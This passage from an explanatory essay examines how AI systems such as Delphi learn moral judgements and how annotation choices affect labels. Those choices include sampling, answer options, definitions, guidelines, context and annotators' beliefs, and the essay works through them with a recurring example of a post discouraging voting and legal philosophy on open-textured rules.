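Most of these are failures of prediction, since presumably no group of annotators thinks that drumming becomes rude at half past twelve. A different kind of known failure is Delphi's answer of "it's normal" to a question about eating with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean. American annotators might well have given the same answer. If so, Delphi predicted its annotators' view correctly but was wrong about how many people in India see the practice.

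To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups into about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of all cases and in 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements read "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Part of the original error may therefore come from ambiguity, because "have the right" can also describe how the world currently treats poor people.

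The researchers assumed that all groups should have all these rights, so they counted every denial by Delphi as evidence of bias. Few people would object to that assumption, but it is a moral premise that the researchers supplied themselves. If they had judged Delphi purely by how well it predicted the annotators' opinions, a denial would have been an error only if the annotators would have affirmed the right.

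Delphi+, an improved version of Delphi, was also trained on answers to 78,131 more questions, many of them about gender, race, religion or nationality. The questions came from the public website, and at least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each. Denials fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, though for religious groups they rose from 0.22% to 0.44%. Since more answers from crowd workers reduced the overall error, some of the apparent prejudice probably arose because Delphi predicted the workers' answers poorly, rather than because the workers were prejudiced.

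Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. Its website received over four million queries, and other researchers used the model to steer software agents away from harmful acts in text-based games and to make chatbots safer. Jiang and colleagues note that millions of people now use general-purpose chatbots as decision aids. These chatbots also produce sentences such as "that would be wrong".

### Does predicting a judgement set a norm?

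Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi's task as descriptive ethics. They contrast the descriptive statement "people think abandoning babies is bad" with the prescriptive statement "abandoning babies is bad". Delphi's answers look prescriptive, because they consist of phrases such as "it's bad", with no reference to what people think.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, developed their earlier response to Delphi into a critique of all systems of this kind, which they call unsafe at any accuracy. Its core can be set out in five steps:

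1. A system that answers moral questions issues moral verdicts.
2. Moral verdicts guide conduct.
3. So the system creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intend.
4. Averaging conflicting moral views does not yield a coherent ethical position.
5. So the system sets norms without a coherent ethical position behind them.

The argument for step 1 is that a moral judgement ranks acts or states of the world as better or worse, so producing one is normative regardless of context. Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts what people think, and that they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgements. "Regardless of context" seems too strong. A pollster who reads out "it's wrong" as the most common answer has not condemned anything, because the listeners know it is a poll result. Delphi's users saw "it's wrong" with no indication of who thought so or how many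 disagreed. So step 1 is right about Delphi, but it would be wrong about a system that answered "about 70% of US crowd workers would call this wrong".

On step 2, the Delphi team responds that it designed Delphi to predict judgements, not to prescribe a moral truth. The website warned against using the outputs as advice for humans. Whether people behaved differently after reading Delphi's answers is an empirical question, and Talat and colleagues argue the point without measuring it. Their argument is stronger when software acts on the answers. In one of the Delphi team's experiments, a language model wrote several candidates for the next sentence of a story, and the program kept one that Delphi scored as highly acceptable. Human raters judged the resulting stories 12% to 31% better than the strongest alternatives on qualities such as care and fairness. Readers of those stories see no moral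 judgement, so a disclaimer can't help, and the predicted opinions of crowd workers determine what the characters do.

If both steps hold for some use of a system, step 3 follows for that use. But an ordinary opinion survey may also influence norms by leading people to conform to what most others think, and Talat and colleagues accept surveys as a proper tool of descriptive ethics, so influence on norms can't be their whole objection. Delphi differs from a survey because nobody is accountable for its answers. A crowd worker can explain an answer or take it back, but once a model has merged millions of answers, a new judgement belongs to no particular person or organisation, and someone who objects has nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues point out that European Union law lets citizens challenge some automated decisions, which would be hard to do on principle if a moral prediction were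 hidden inside a larger system. The lack of accountability is the strongest part of their case, and the objection would still apply if Delphi's predictions were perfect.

Talat and colleagues say there is no reason to expect the average moral opinion to be right, because morality has no single verifiable answer. They contrast this with a contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close to the truth. They give the example of anti-Roma prejudice, which majorities hold in some parts of Europe and which a model could learn from their judgements. They also argue that conflicting opinions are to be expected in a survey, but that a normative system built from them would contradict itself.

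Majority voting can indeed produce a contradiction from people who are each consistent. Suppose three annotators consider Ana, who told a friend she would "probably" come to a party and then stayed at home:

| | Is breaking a promise always wrong? | Did Ana break a promise? | Did Ana do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator B | yes | no | no |
| Annotator C | no | yes | no |
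| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A model trained on the majority answers would learn that breaking a promise is always wrong, that Ana broke one, and that she did nothing wrong. This example shows only that averaging can produce contradictions. It doesn't explain Delphi's answers about drums, which look like model errors. Incoherence is probably the smaller problem, because a majority view can be consistent and still be unjust, as prejudice often is.

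Jiang and colleagues agree that a crowd can share a prejudice. They appeal to John Rawls, an American moral philosopher who proposed in 1951 that one could discover people's moral values by finding patterns in their judgements of many cases. By 1971 he held that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice and common judgements correcting each other. They say Delphi supplies only the part that starts from judgements.

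Delphi's developers also built a prototype that combines its judgements with written moral principles. The prototype breaks an act such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts and collects Delphi's judgement of each part. It then adds judgements based on ten rules, including "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. Finally, it marks which judgements conflict and searches for the answer that best satisfies the logical constraints between them.

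That is a reasonable answer to the charge of incoherence, but it weakens the claim to be merely descriptive. The researchers chose Gert's rules, and the rules can overturn a correct prediction of what the annotators would say, so the prototype's output is closer to a moral judgement than Delphi's was.

### How a dataset takes a view of morality

The Delphi team trained its model on examples partly to keep the researchers' own values out as far as possible. Jiang and colleagues concede that some value-laden choices remained, including a large one about what to count as moral. They covered both morality and social convention, citing moral psychologists who find no coherent line between the two.

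Talat and colleagues object that Delphi's answers mix moral judgements with medical, religious and political ones. Delphi answered "it's bad" to "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral criticism. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both if you are Mormon and if you are pregnant. Labelling such cases involves taking a position on whether harming oneself is a moral matter and whether religious rules bind only believers.

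The choice of situations matters too. Talat and colleagues trace much of the material in three of the datasets behind the original Delphi to "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Such posts are much more often about roommates, weddings and ex-partners than about weighing mass killing against economic benefits, which may be why Delphi failed so badly on such questions. Nobody knows what a representative sample of all moral situations would look like, so adding forum posts would not settle whether the sample is a good one.

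ETHICS (Hendrycks et al., 2021) leaves out contested cases to avoid disputes over its labels. Its scenarios include "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people", labelled acceptable, and "I smothered the crying baby in my arms", labelled unacceptable. A model that gets these wrong has plainly made a mistake. But a high score reveals little about how the model would answer in cases that divide people, where guidance might be most useful.

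Scruples, Lourie and colleagues' collection of online anecdotes, instead keeps the distribution of verdicts. A model can correctly predict that a forum will split 60 to 40 over a quarrel without determining who was at fault. Scruples also contains pairs of actions, and annotators picked the less ethical action in each pair. The original Delphi learned from these pairs too.

NormBank (Ziems et al., 2023) is separate from Delphi's Commonsense Norm Bank. It records the behaviour people expect of someone in a given role and setting. Such an expectation can be accurate without being a moral endorsement. For example, everyone in a firm that hides its accidents may expect a new employee to keep quiet about them.

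A moral benchmark can have a ground truth if its makers specify what the labels describe. Labels can record facts such as a forum's 60 to 40 vote or people's expectation of silence in a particular setting. Some tasks in ETHICS instead use a particular moral theory as the standard, so an answer can be correct according to utilitarianism whether or not utilitarianism is true. After further training on 100 examples per task, Delphi was right on 85% of the utilitarian comparisons. It solved 50% of the items on deontology, which judges acts by duties. An item counted as solved only if the model classified all four versions of a scenario correctly.

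A benchmark's labels need to be morally true only if its makers claim that a high score shows a grasp of right and wrong. That claim is most plausible for ETHICS, since hardly anyone doubts that smothering a baby is wrong. But readers are confident about that because of their own moral beliefs, and would stay confident if they learned that the annotators had disagreed. Agreement among annotators can't justify that confidence. In a society where everyone the researchers asked accepted slavery, filtering for agreement would have kept "owning a slave is acceptable" as a clear case.

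### Telling moral standards from other standards

If one label can mean immoral, unhealthy or impolite, a model trained on such labels might not distinguish between them. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested whether 14 language models handle moral judgement separately from other kinds of judgement. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and were not trained specifically on Delphi's data.

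The researchers first needed labels that kept the standards apart. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version was better than the other:

| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | comforting a crying child | mocking a crying child |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | inspecting the tent before a camping trip | forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | greeting the host at a party | avoiding the host |
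| Aesthetic | trimming the hedges of a historic mansion | hacking the hedges |
| Epistemic (reasoning and evidence) | verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | trusting the statistic |

Another group of pairs described good and bad things without any judgement of conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which standard the researchers intended. They chose the better version in each pair and decided whether the comparison involved judging anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they rated how much the difference involved each of the five standards, from 0 to 3. They could give several standards high ratings for the same pair.

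The researchers kept 227 pairs on which at least four of the five annotators picked the intended version as better and identified the intended class of standard. The moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. This gap is partly due to the filter, which removed pairs where a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.98 on which version was better but 0.74 on which standard applied. People seem to agree more easily that something is bad than on why it is bad.

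Liga and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words into the processing of later ones. An earlier search had picked out ten heads in each model that appeared to be related to morality. The models read a phrase followed by "is" or "is morally", and the researchers recorded whether a word like "good" or a word like "wrong" was more likely to come next. To measure how much a head changed the answer, they copied its output from the better version of the phrase into the worse version.

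The models used those ten heads for every standard. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for the other kinds of conduct (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the heads reduced the models' preference for the better version by about 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the others. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads mattered just as much for winning or losing a raffle, which involves no good or bad conduct.

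Other apparently moral parts of the models responded mainly to vocabulary. The researchers described a model's internal state as a combination of learned patterns, called features. The features that an earlier comparison had linked to moral prompts were nearly as active for a phrase about the harvest as for a moral one, as long as the phrase ended in "is morally". Without that ending, they were barely active, even for moral phrases.

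Yet the models did hold information about which standard applied. When the prompt ended "is a matter of", the most likely of the five standards matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing the internal information about morality weakened moral judgements by 2% to 11% and affected other judgements less or not at all. The models also sometimes judged it worse to drive off without fastening a child's seatbelt than without fastening one's own.

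These results come from small models completing short English phrases outside their usual chat format, so larger chatbots may work differently. When the models had to choose between two labelled options, the ten heads clearly mattered in only about half of the models. The experiment examines how models produce judgements, so it doesn't show whether those judgements are correct.

When a model labels something "bad", that is weak evidence that it has treated the thing as a moral matter. Asking separately which standard it applied is a practical precaution and might get a usable answer. Annotators are worth asking too, because the label alone does not show whether someone who marks the Ward 5 post "bad" means that it harms voters, makes a claim without evidence or is rude.

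## How instructions, categories and definitions decide the labels

The designer of a labelling task can prevent or cause some of this confusion about "bad" before any annotator starts work. The designer chooses the posts, lists the possible answers, defines the key term and decides how much of the surrounding conversation annotators see. Changing any of these choices can change the label on the Ward 5 post, even if nobody changes their mind about the post.

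### Which posts annotators see

No social network can label every post, so it labels a sample. A search for the word "election" would miss the Ward 5 post, which mentions votes and machines but doesn't use that word, so the post would get no label. A sample of posts that users have reported would include it only if someone had complained. A random sample avoids both problems, but most posts are about things like dinner and football, and annotators might read thousands before finding one that discourages voting.

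The sample also affects how much a definition appears to matter. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three language models label the same texts under several published definitions of the same concept. They deliberately included doubtful cases among their texts about protests, and swapping one definition of "protest" for another changed 40% to 47% of the labels on average, depending on the model. They drew their texts for hate speech at random from an existing collection, and swapping definitions changed only 3% to 5% of those labels. But no model labelled more than 3.3% of the random texts as hate speech under any definition, which left few labels that could change, so the smaller effect doesn't show that hate speech is the clearer concept.

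Annotators may also judge a post differently depending on the other posts in the batch. People looking for something rare usually say yes less often, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, but some experiments have found the reverse. Participants in one series began to see innocuous requests as unethical once truly unethical ones became rare, even when the researchers warned them about this and paid them to resist it. The direction of the effect seems to depend partly on whether people learn after each answer if they were right. Annotators who rarely see posts that discourage voting might therefore overlook the Ward 5 post, or they might start to see discouragement in ordinary complaints about queues.

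### The answers on offer

If the possible answers are "threat", "insult" and "neither", the Ward 5 post is "neither". If the designer adds "discourages voting", that becomes the obvious label. If the list contains both "false claim" and "discourages voting" but annotators may pick only one, some will pick the first and others the second, and the dataset will show disagreement between people who think exactly the same about the post.

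Screen layout can also affect the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 people in the United States label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using the same definitions but five different layouts. When both categories appeared on one screen and annotators ticked whichever applied, 26.8% of the answers were "hate speech". When annotators went through all their tweets for hate speech first, and only then for offensive language, the figure was 33.5%. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the usual choice in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. They also note that survey respondents often settle for a good-enough answer, which might explain why people select fewer categories from a list than when asked about each one separately.

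The effect carried over into trained models. Models trained on the single-screen answers were the least accurate at predicting offensive language on a test set that pooled all five layouts, though the gap was only 2 or 3 percentage points. Without an independent standard, nobody can tell which layout produced the right share of hate speech. If each tweet has a true answer, some layouts add errors, but if not, the designer has slightly changed the concept being labelled by rearranging the screen.

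Designers also decide whether annotators may say that they don't know. Most annotators asked whether the Ward 5 post is false have no way to find out, so a yes-or-no question forces them to guess. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate the answers a person would consider reasonable from the one they pick when they may pick only one. Suppose 20% of annotators accept only "false", 20% accept only "not false" and 60% could accept either. If people in the last group pick "false" with probability f, then

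share of "false" answers = 0.2 + 0.6 × f.

The share is 74% when f is 0.9 and 26% when f is 0.1, although opinions about the post are the same in both cases. A share of 74% could also come from a crowd in which 74% are sure the post is false and the rest are sure it isn't. A "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, would distinguish the two crowds.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how this affects the choice of a model grader by having five commercial language models rate comments for toxicity. The usual method is to select the model that best matches people's forced choices. It picked a model that performed as much as 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers.

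*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), which asked 480 people to identify digits in images, argues that offering annotators an "unsure" option doesn't encourage laziness, and that their choosing it is a useful sign that an item is hard. Language models may use such an option less reliably. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to the possible answers led one model to choose it on 42% of the problems in a logic test. The researchers attribute this to the presence of an extra option, whatever the option means.

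If the classifier requires a yes or a no, someone still has to decide what to do with the unsure answers. Under one strict definition of protest, a model in the experiment by Mamaev and colleagues labelled 9.1% of the texts as protests and 63.2% as indeterminate, mostly because news reports often omit facts that the definition requires, such as the size of the crowd. Counting every indeterminate text as a protest would raise the share of protests to 72.3%.

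### What annotators know about a post

An annotator who sees only the text of the Ward 5 post has to make assumptions about the message above it and when it was posted. If the message above it was "Guess what my uncle will post this year", the post is an imitation of the uncle. If the post appeared the morning after the polls closed, it could not have kept anyone from voting in that election.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that designers usually provide little context of this kind, although it can greatly change the answers. In one study they describe, annotators judged hate speech differently when they had information about the author's likely race or dialect. Balagopalan's group found that annotators also answer differently when they know they are judging a violation. In a survey of crowd workers, more than half wanted more context for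 confusing tasks, and more than two thirds thought knowing the purpose of the labels would help.

Showing annotators more context can bias their labels. If they know the party membership of a post's author, for instance, they might favour their own side. The classifier also needs access to whatever information the annotators used. If they read the whole conversation but the classifier receives only the post, the training data may contain identical texts with opposite labels, which the classifier has no way to tell apart.

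Some definitions can't be applied without context. Mamaev and colleagues tested definitions of fake news on single-sentence claims, but one definition depends on facts about the news outlet, which the sentences didn't contain. Under five of the six fake-news prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave nearly every claim the same label. When it relabelled one batch of 50 claims with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude".

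### Competing definitions of one word

The guideline's definition of discouraging voting determines the label for the Ward 5 post. If the definition is "telling people not to vote", the post qualifies. If it is "giving false information that could stop someone from voting", the label depends on whether what the post says about the machines is true, which the annotator can't tell. If it is "threatening or bribing voters", the post doesn't qualify.

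Definitions also affect which events researchers count as protests. Mamaev and colleagues gave their models five definitions of protest from existing datasets and codebooks. One dataset counts demonstrations of three or more people, while another requires at least 50. A gathering of about a dozen people outside a high school to demand a school board member's resignation was therefore a protest under the first definition but not the second. Across the five definitions and three models, the share of texts labelled as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%.

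Some of that variation could come from the phrasing, since language models sometimes change their answers when someone rewords a prompt. Mamaev and colleagues therefore paraphrased two of the protest definitions without changing their requirements. Two wordings of the same definition gave different labels on 6% to 12% of the texts, far fewer than two different definitions did. So the models responded to the requirements, though imperfectly. Two definitions of assassination differed only in that one required the victim to die, so every text that met the narrower definition should also have met the broader one. The models' labels contradicted this in 5% to 10% of such cases.

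A category's name can also outweigh its definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, kept the category names in three political datasets but shuffled the definitions, so that "rally", for example, might be given the definition of a march. On reports of protests, a small model, Mistral-7B, gave the answer that fitted the new definition 11% of the time and the one that fitted the original pairing 56% of the time. This result is compatible with Mamaev's, because Mamaev's definitions were all defensible meanings of the same word, whereas the shuffled ones contradicted the category name. The two experiments also used different models. Still, a network that names a category "election fraud" and then defines it as discouraging turnout shouldn't count on a model to ignore the name.

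### One kind of bias under three definitions

People might be less easily swayed by definitions, since they already have some idea of what a word like "bias" means. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. In their study, 354 people in the United States each read six news articles from a set of 300. For each article, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that it contained each of four kinds of bias.

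For each kind of bias, the researchers wrote definitions based on three concepts from earlier research. Linguistic bias, for example, could mean loaded word choice ("police crushed a mob" instead of "police dispersed the crowd"), grammar that hides who did something ("benefits were cut"), or demeaning labels such as "junkies". They wrote a short definition of each concept with one example, and a long definition with more explanation and three examples. Every participant saw one of the six definitions, chosen at random, for each kind of bias. Four language models then rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions.

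| Kind of bias | What the three definitions target | Largest gap between definitions, people | Largest gap, language models | Agreement within one definition (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | word choice; hidden agents; demeaning labels | 0.8 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Gender | who is visible; stereotypes; irrelevant personal detail | 0.3 | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Political | favourable or hostile tone; choice of issues; framing of events | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.56 |
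| Context | missing facts; unequal treatment of sources; needless emotional detail | 0.2 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.18 |

On the six-point scale, people's average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 under the definition about word choice, 3.40 under the one about grammar and 2.97 under the one about labels. For political bias, the largest gap between definitions was only 0.19 points. The researchers infer from this that people share a fairly stable idea of political bias. It could also mean that the three political definitions were more alike than the linguistic ones, since an article with a hostile tone will often frame events in a hostile way too.

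The length of the definition mattered little. People gave linguistic bias an average rating of 3.50 with the long definitions and 3.24 with the short ones, and ratings for the other three kinds of bias did not differ significantly between the two. Agreement was only slightly higher with long definitions (0.40) than with short ones (0.35).

*Alpha* refers to Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Overall alpha was 0.39. Two people who rated the same article under the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average, more than any change of definition moved the average human rating. The choice of rater can therefore matter more than the definition for a single article, but the definition may still matter more across a whole dataset, because individual differences tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate and a shift caused by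 the definition does not.

Changing the definition shifted the language models' ratings more than people's in every case but one. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which gave almost every article the lowest rating for gender bias whatever the definition. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a broad idea of bias to the task while models follow the wording more literally, but they didn't test this explanation. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so a developer couldn't use it to tell when a different definition would have changed the rating.

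The sizes of these effects depend on the definitions. The researchers wrote them all and made the three in each category as different as they could justify, so two guidelines from real newsrooms might produce smaller gaps. The researchers also standardised the definitions' length and style, which makes it more likely that differences in meaning caused the gaps.

### The annotator's own view or the guideline's

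Longer instructions had a much larger effect in an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the terms descriptive and prescriptive annotation. A descriptive dataset works like a detailed opinion survey, so it suits a researcher who wants to know how many people find the Ward 5 post discouraging. A network that wants a classifier to enforce its policy needs a prescriptive dataset.

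Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they object that designers often leave the choice open and end up with labels that serve neither purpose. One hate speech dataset gave annotators 11 detailed criteria, but one of these was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, so annotators had to consult their own opinions to apply it. The media bias experiment also mixed the two approaches. Participants received a definition, but the statement they rated began "In my opinion". Their low agreement could therefore come from different views, different readings of the definition or carelessness.

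In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. All the tweets were ones on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three groups:

- The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"
- The prescriptive group judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a detailed guideline to consult and an instruction to set personal feelings aside.
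- The control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members.

Two people in the descriptive group gave the same answer 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. To correct for chance, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

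where A is the observed agreement and C the agreement expected by chance. The reported figures imply a C of about 0.715 for the prescriptive group, which gives (0.937 − 0.715) / (1 − 0.715), or 0.78. Kappa was 0.20 for the descriptive group and 0.15 for the control group.

So a short definition and an appeal for objectivity did not increase agreement, while a detailed guideline increased it greatly, even on tweets that people had already disagreed about. This fits with the weak effect of definition length in the media bias experiment, because the long definitions there added more examples of the same idea but no rules for borderline cases.

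High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. If a guideline made any post that names a ward a violation, annotators would agree almost perfectly, and they would mark both the Ward 5 post and "The Ward 5 polling station opens at seven" as violations. High agreement suggests that annotators are following the guideline, but they might all be misreading the same sentence. Comparing their labels with answers from the people who wrote the guideline would reveal a shared misreading, but it wouldn't show whether the rule is a good one, which is a normative question.

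### Whether a longer guideline can remove judgement

A detailed guideline can raise kappa to 0.78, but Röttger and colleagues doubt that anyone can write one that covers every case. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a general reason for such doubts in *The Concept of Law* (1961), with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and a dictionary won't settle it. General words have a core of plain cases and a fringe of unclear ones in which someone has to decide whether the rule applies, a feature of rules that Hart called their *open texture*.

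He argued that rule-makers can't avoid it because they can't foresee every combination of facts and so haven't fully decided what they want. People who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have considered whether a child's pleasure in a toy car is worth some noise. If they haven't, someone has to decide when a child brings one to the park.

The same thing happens with the rule "do not discourage people from voting". The Ward 5 post is a plain case because it tells readers not to turn up. "The queue at Ward 5 is four hours long" is a doubtful case because it is useful information that will probably keep some people at home. The designer could add that accurate practical information is allowed. That would permit the post about the queue, but it would be unclear whether it also permits a post that was accurate at nine o'clock and is still circulating at noon, when the queue has gone,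 or one that gives the length of the queue and adds "I gave up". Further rules could cover both, but, as Hart argued about rules for interpreting rules, they would also consist of general words with doubtful cases of their own.

A longer guideline can therefore remove the need for judgement in the cases its writers anticipated, which may be most of the cases annotators meet, but it can't do so for every case. Agreement figures don't reliably show how many gaps remain in the guideline. The 6% of comparisons in which the prescriptive group still disagreed could reflect gaps or lapses of attention. Annotators with similar backgrounds may also all fill a gap in the same way without noticing that the guideline didn't settle the question.

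Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, objected to an earlier version of Hart's argument in 1958. He argued that even the plain cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the ban is meant for it. For the network, the equivalent is a fact-checker who quotes the Ward 5 post in full to refute it. If Fuller is right, annotators need judgement in the core as well, at least to notice when a plain case is strange.

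Long guidelines also cause practical problems. The guideline for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 was 300 pages long. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, one practitioner argued that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand a guideline. Others complained of too little detail, such as instructions to mark "relevant" pedestrians that never defined relevance. The causes of disagreement listed in the study include overcomplicated guidelines, missing criteria and unrealistic attempts to eliminate all ambiguity without regular updates.

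### Detailed rules or discretion

The argument for detailed rules is strongest from the point of view of the people whose posts the network removes. If two people post the Ward 5 claim on the same day, it seems unfair for only one post to stay up because its annotator was more lenient. When the rules are published, people can also know in advance what they may write. Someone who appeals can argue that a particular clause doesn't apply, which is hard to do against an annotator's overall impression. Röttger and colleagues add that a written guideline makes the chosen belief visible, so outsiders can challenge the rule itself.

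Discretion works better when cases differ in ways the rule ignores. A strict ban on the wording of the Ward 5 post treats the fact-checker and the original author alike, which is consistent but hardly fair. The ban is also easy to evade. "Lovely day for a lie-in, Ward 5" contains no false claim or instruction, but on election morning most readers would take it as a hint not to vote. An annotator who can consider the rule's purpose can handle both posts, but may also be lenient with friends.

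The two approaches also produce different patterns of error. If three annotators each misjudge 10% of posts independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of posts (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If the guideline is wrong about 10% of posts and all three follow it, the majority vote is wrong on 10%, and adding annotators doesn't help. But once someone notices an error in the guideline, the designer can correct it by changing a sentence.

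Hart thought every legal system has to compromise between rules that people can apply without asking an official and issues that are better left open until a real case arises. A labelling guideline can similarly give firm rules for the cases its authors understand and let labellers answer "the guideline does not settle this" for the others, which sends the post to those authors. For a network that removes posts, this seems better than a few vague sentences or an attempt at completeness, because it keeps most decisions predictable and shows the authors where the gaps are. It is slower, and it works only if someone reads those answers and revises the guideline.

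When a network revises a rule, its older labels still follow the old version. If the network adds an exception for quotations in March, some of the violations it recorded in February are now mistakes. When the producers of one protest dataset revised their definition to exclude strikes, the models tested by Mamaev and colleagues gave 80% to 90% of the texts the same label under both definitions. Putting the new rule in the prompt may not be enough for a model trained on the old labels. Mishra and colleagues found that further training on existing labels made models stick more firmly to the original pairing of names and definitions, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They tested shuffled definitions rather than revised ones, so the effect may be smaller for an ordinary revision. Even so, a network that changes its rule should at least record which version each label follows and relabel the affected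 posts.

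## Whose judgements are collected and how disagreement is settled

A network that relabels its posts under a new rule has to choose annotators. Two annotators can read the same guideline and still label the Ward 5 post differently, and a classifier usually needs one answer. So the choice of annotators and the way the network combines their answers can change the label, even with the same question and guideline.

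### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate 40 online comments each, all in English, from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions. Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (0.80 each).

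The differences between regions remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or socio-economic status. Half the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the gaps between regions but did not close them. A short definition also failed to get annotators to agree in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

But a person's region did little to predict their answers. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance (a measure of spread) in the ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

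The researchers suspected that moral values explained some of the individual differences. After rating the comments, participants filled in a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination). People who scored one point above their country's average for care, on a five-point scale, gave ratings 0.14 points higher on average. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points. The country's average had no significant effect for either concern.

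Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography, but their figures support a weaker claim. The 39.5% covers everything that distinguishes one person from another, including a habit of giving high ratings. A two-point difference in care would shift ratings by only 0.28, less than the 0.39 gap between the Arab countries and Oceania. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, larger than the individual effect, but with only 21 countries the researchers couldn't distinguish it from chance.

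### Beliefs about race and ratings of toxicity

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured beliefs closer to the subject of the posts. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearing. Participants also answered questions about their politics and their views on race and free speech.

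Annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs tended to rate the prejudiced posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, on a scale from −1 to 1), and so did more conservative annotators (−0.44). Ratings were higher among annotators who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm (0.53). The annotator's own race mattered much less. Black participants found these posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but did not rate them as significantly more racist.

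The correlation with racist beliefs is so high partly because the questionnaire and the labelling task overlap. The questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and one of the posts was "Where is white history month?" Someone who agrees with that post will probably score high on the questionnaire and is unlikely to call the post racist. Still, anyone recruiting annotators should know how much the label depends on whether the annotator agrees with the post.

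In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, a setup closer to ordinary labelling work. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to give the prejudiced posts lower ratings, but annotators' politics, race and gender were no longer clearly associated with those ratings. Conservative annotators, however, rated posts in African American English as more racist. Black and white annotators did not differ in their ratings of those posts in either study, which surprised the researchers.

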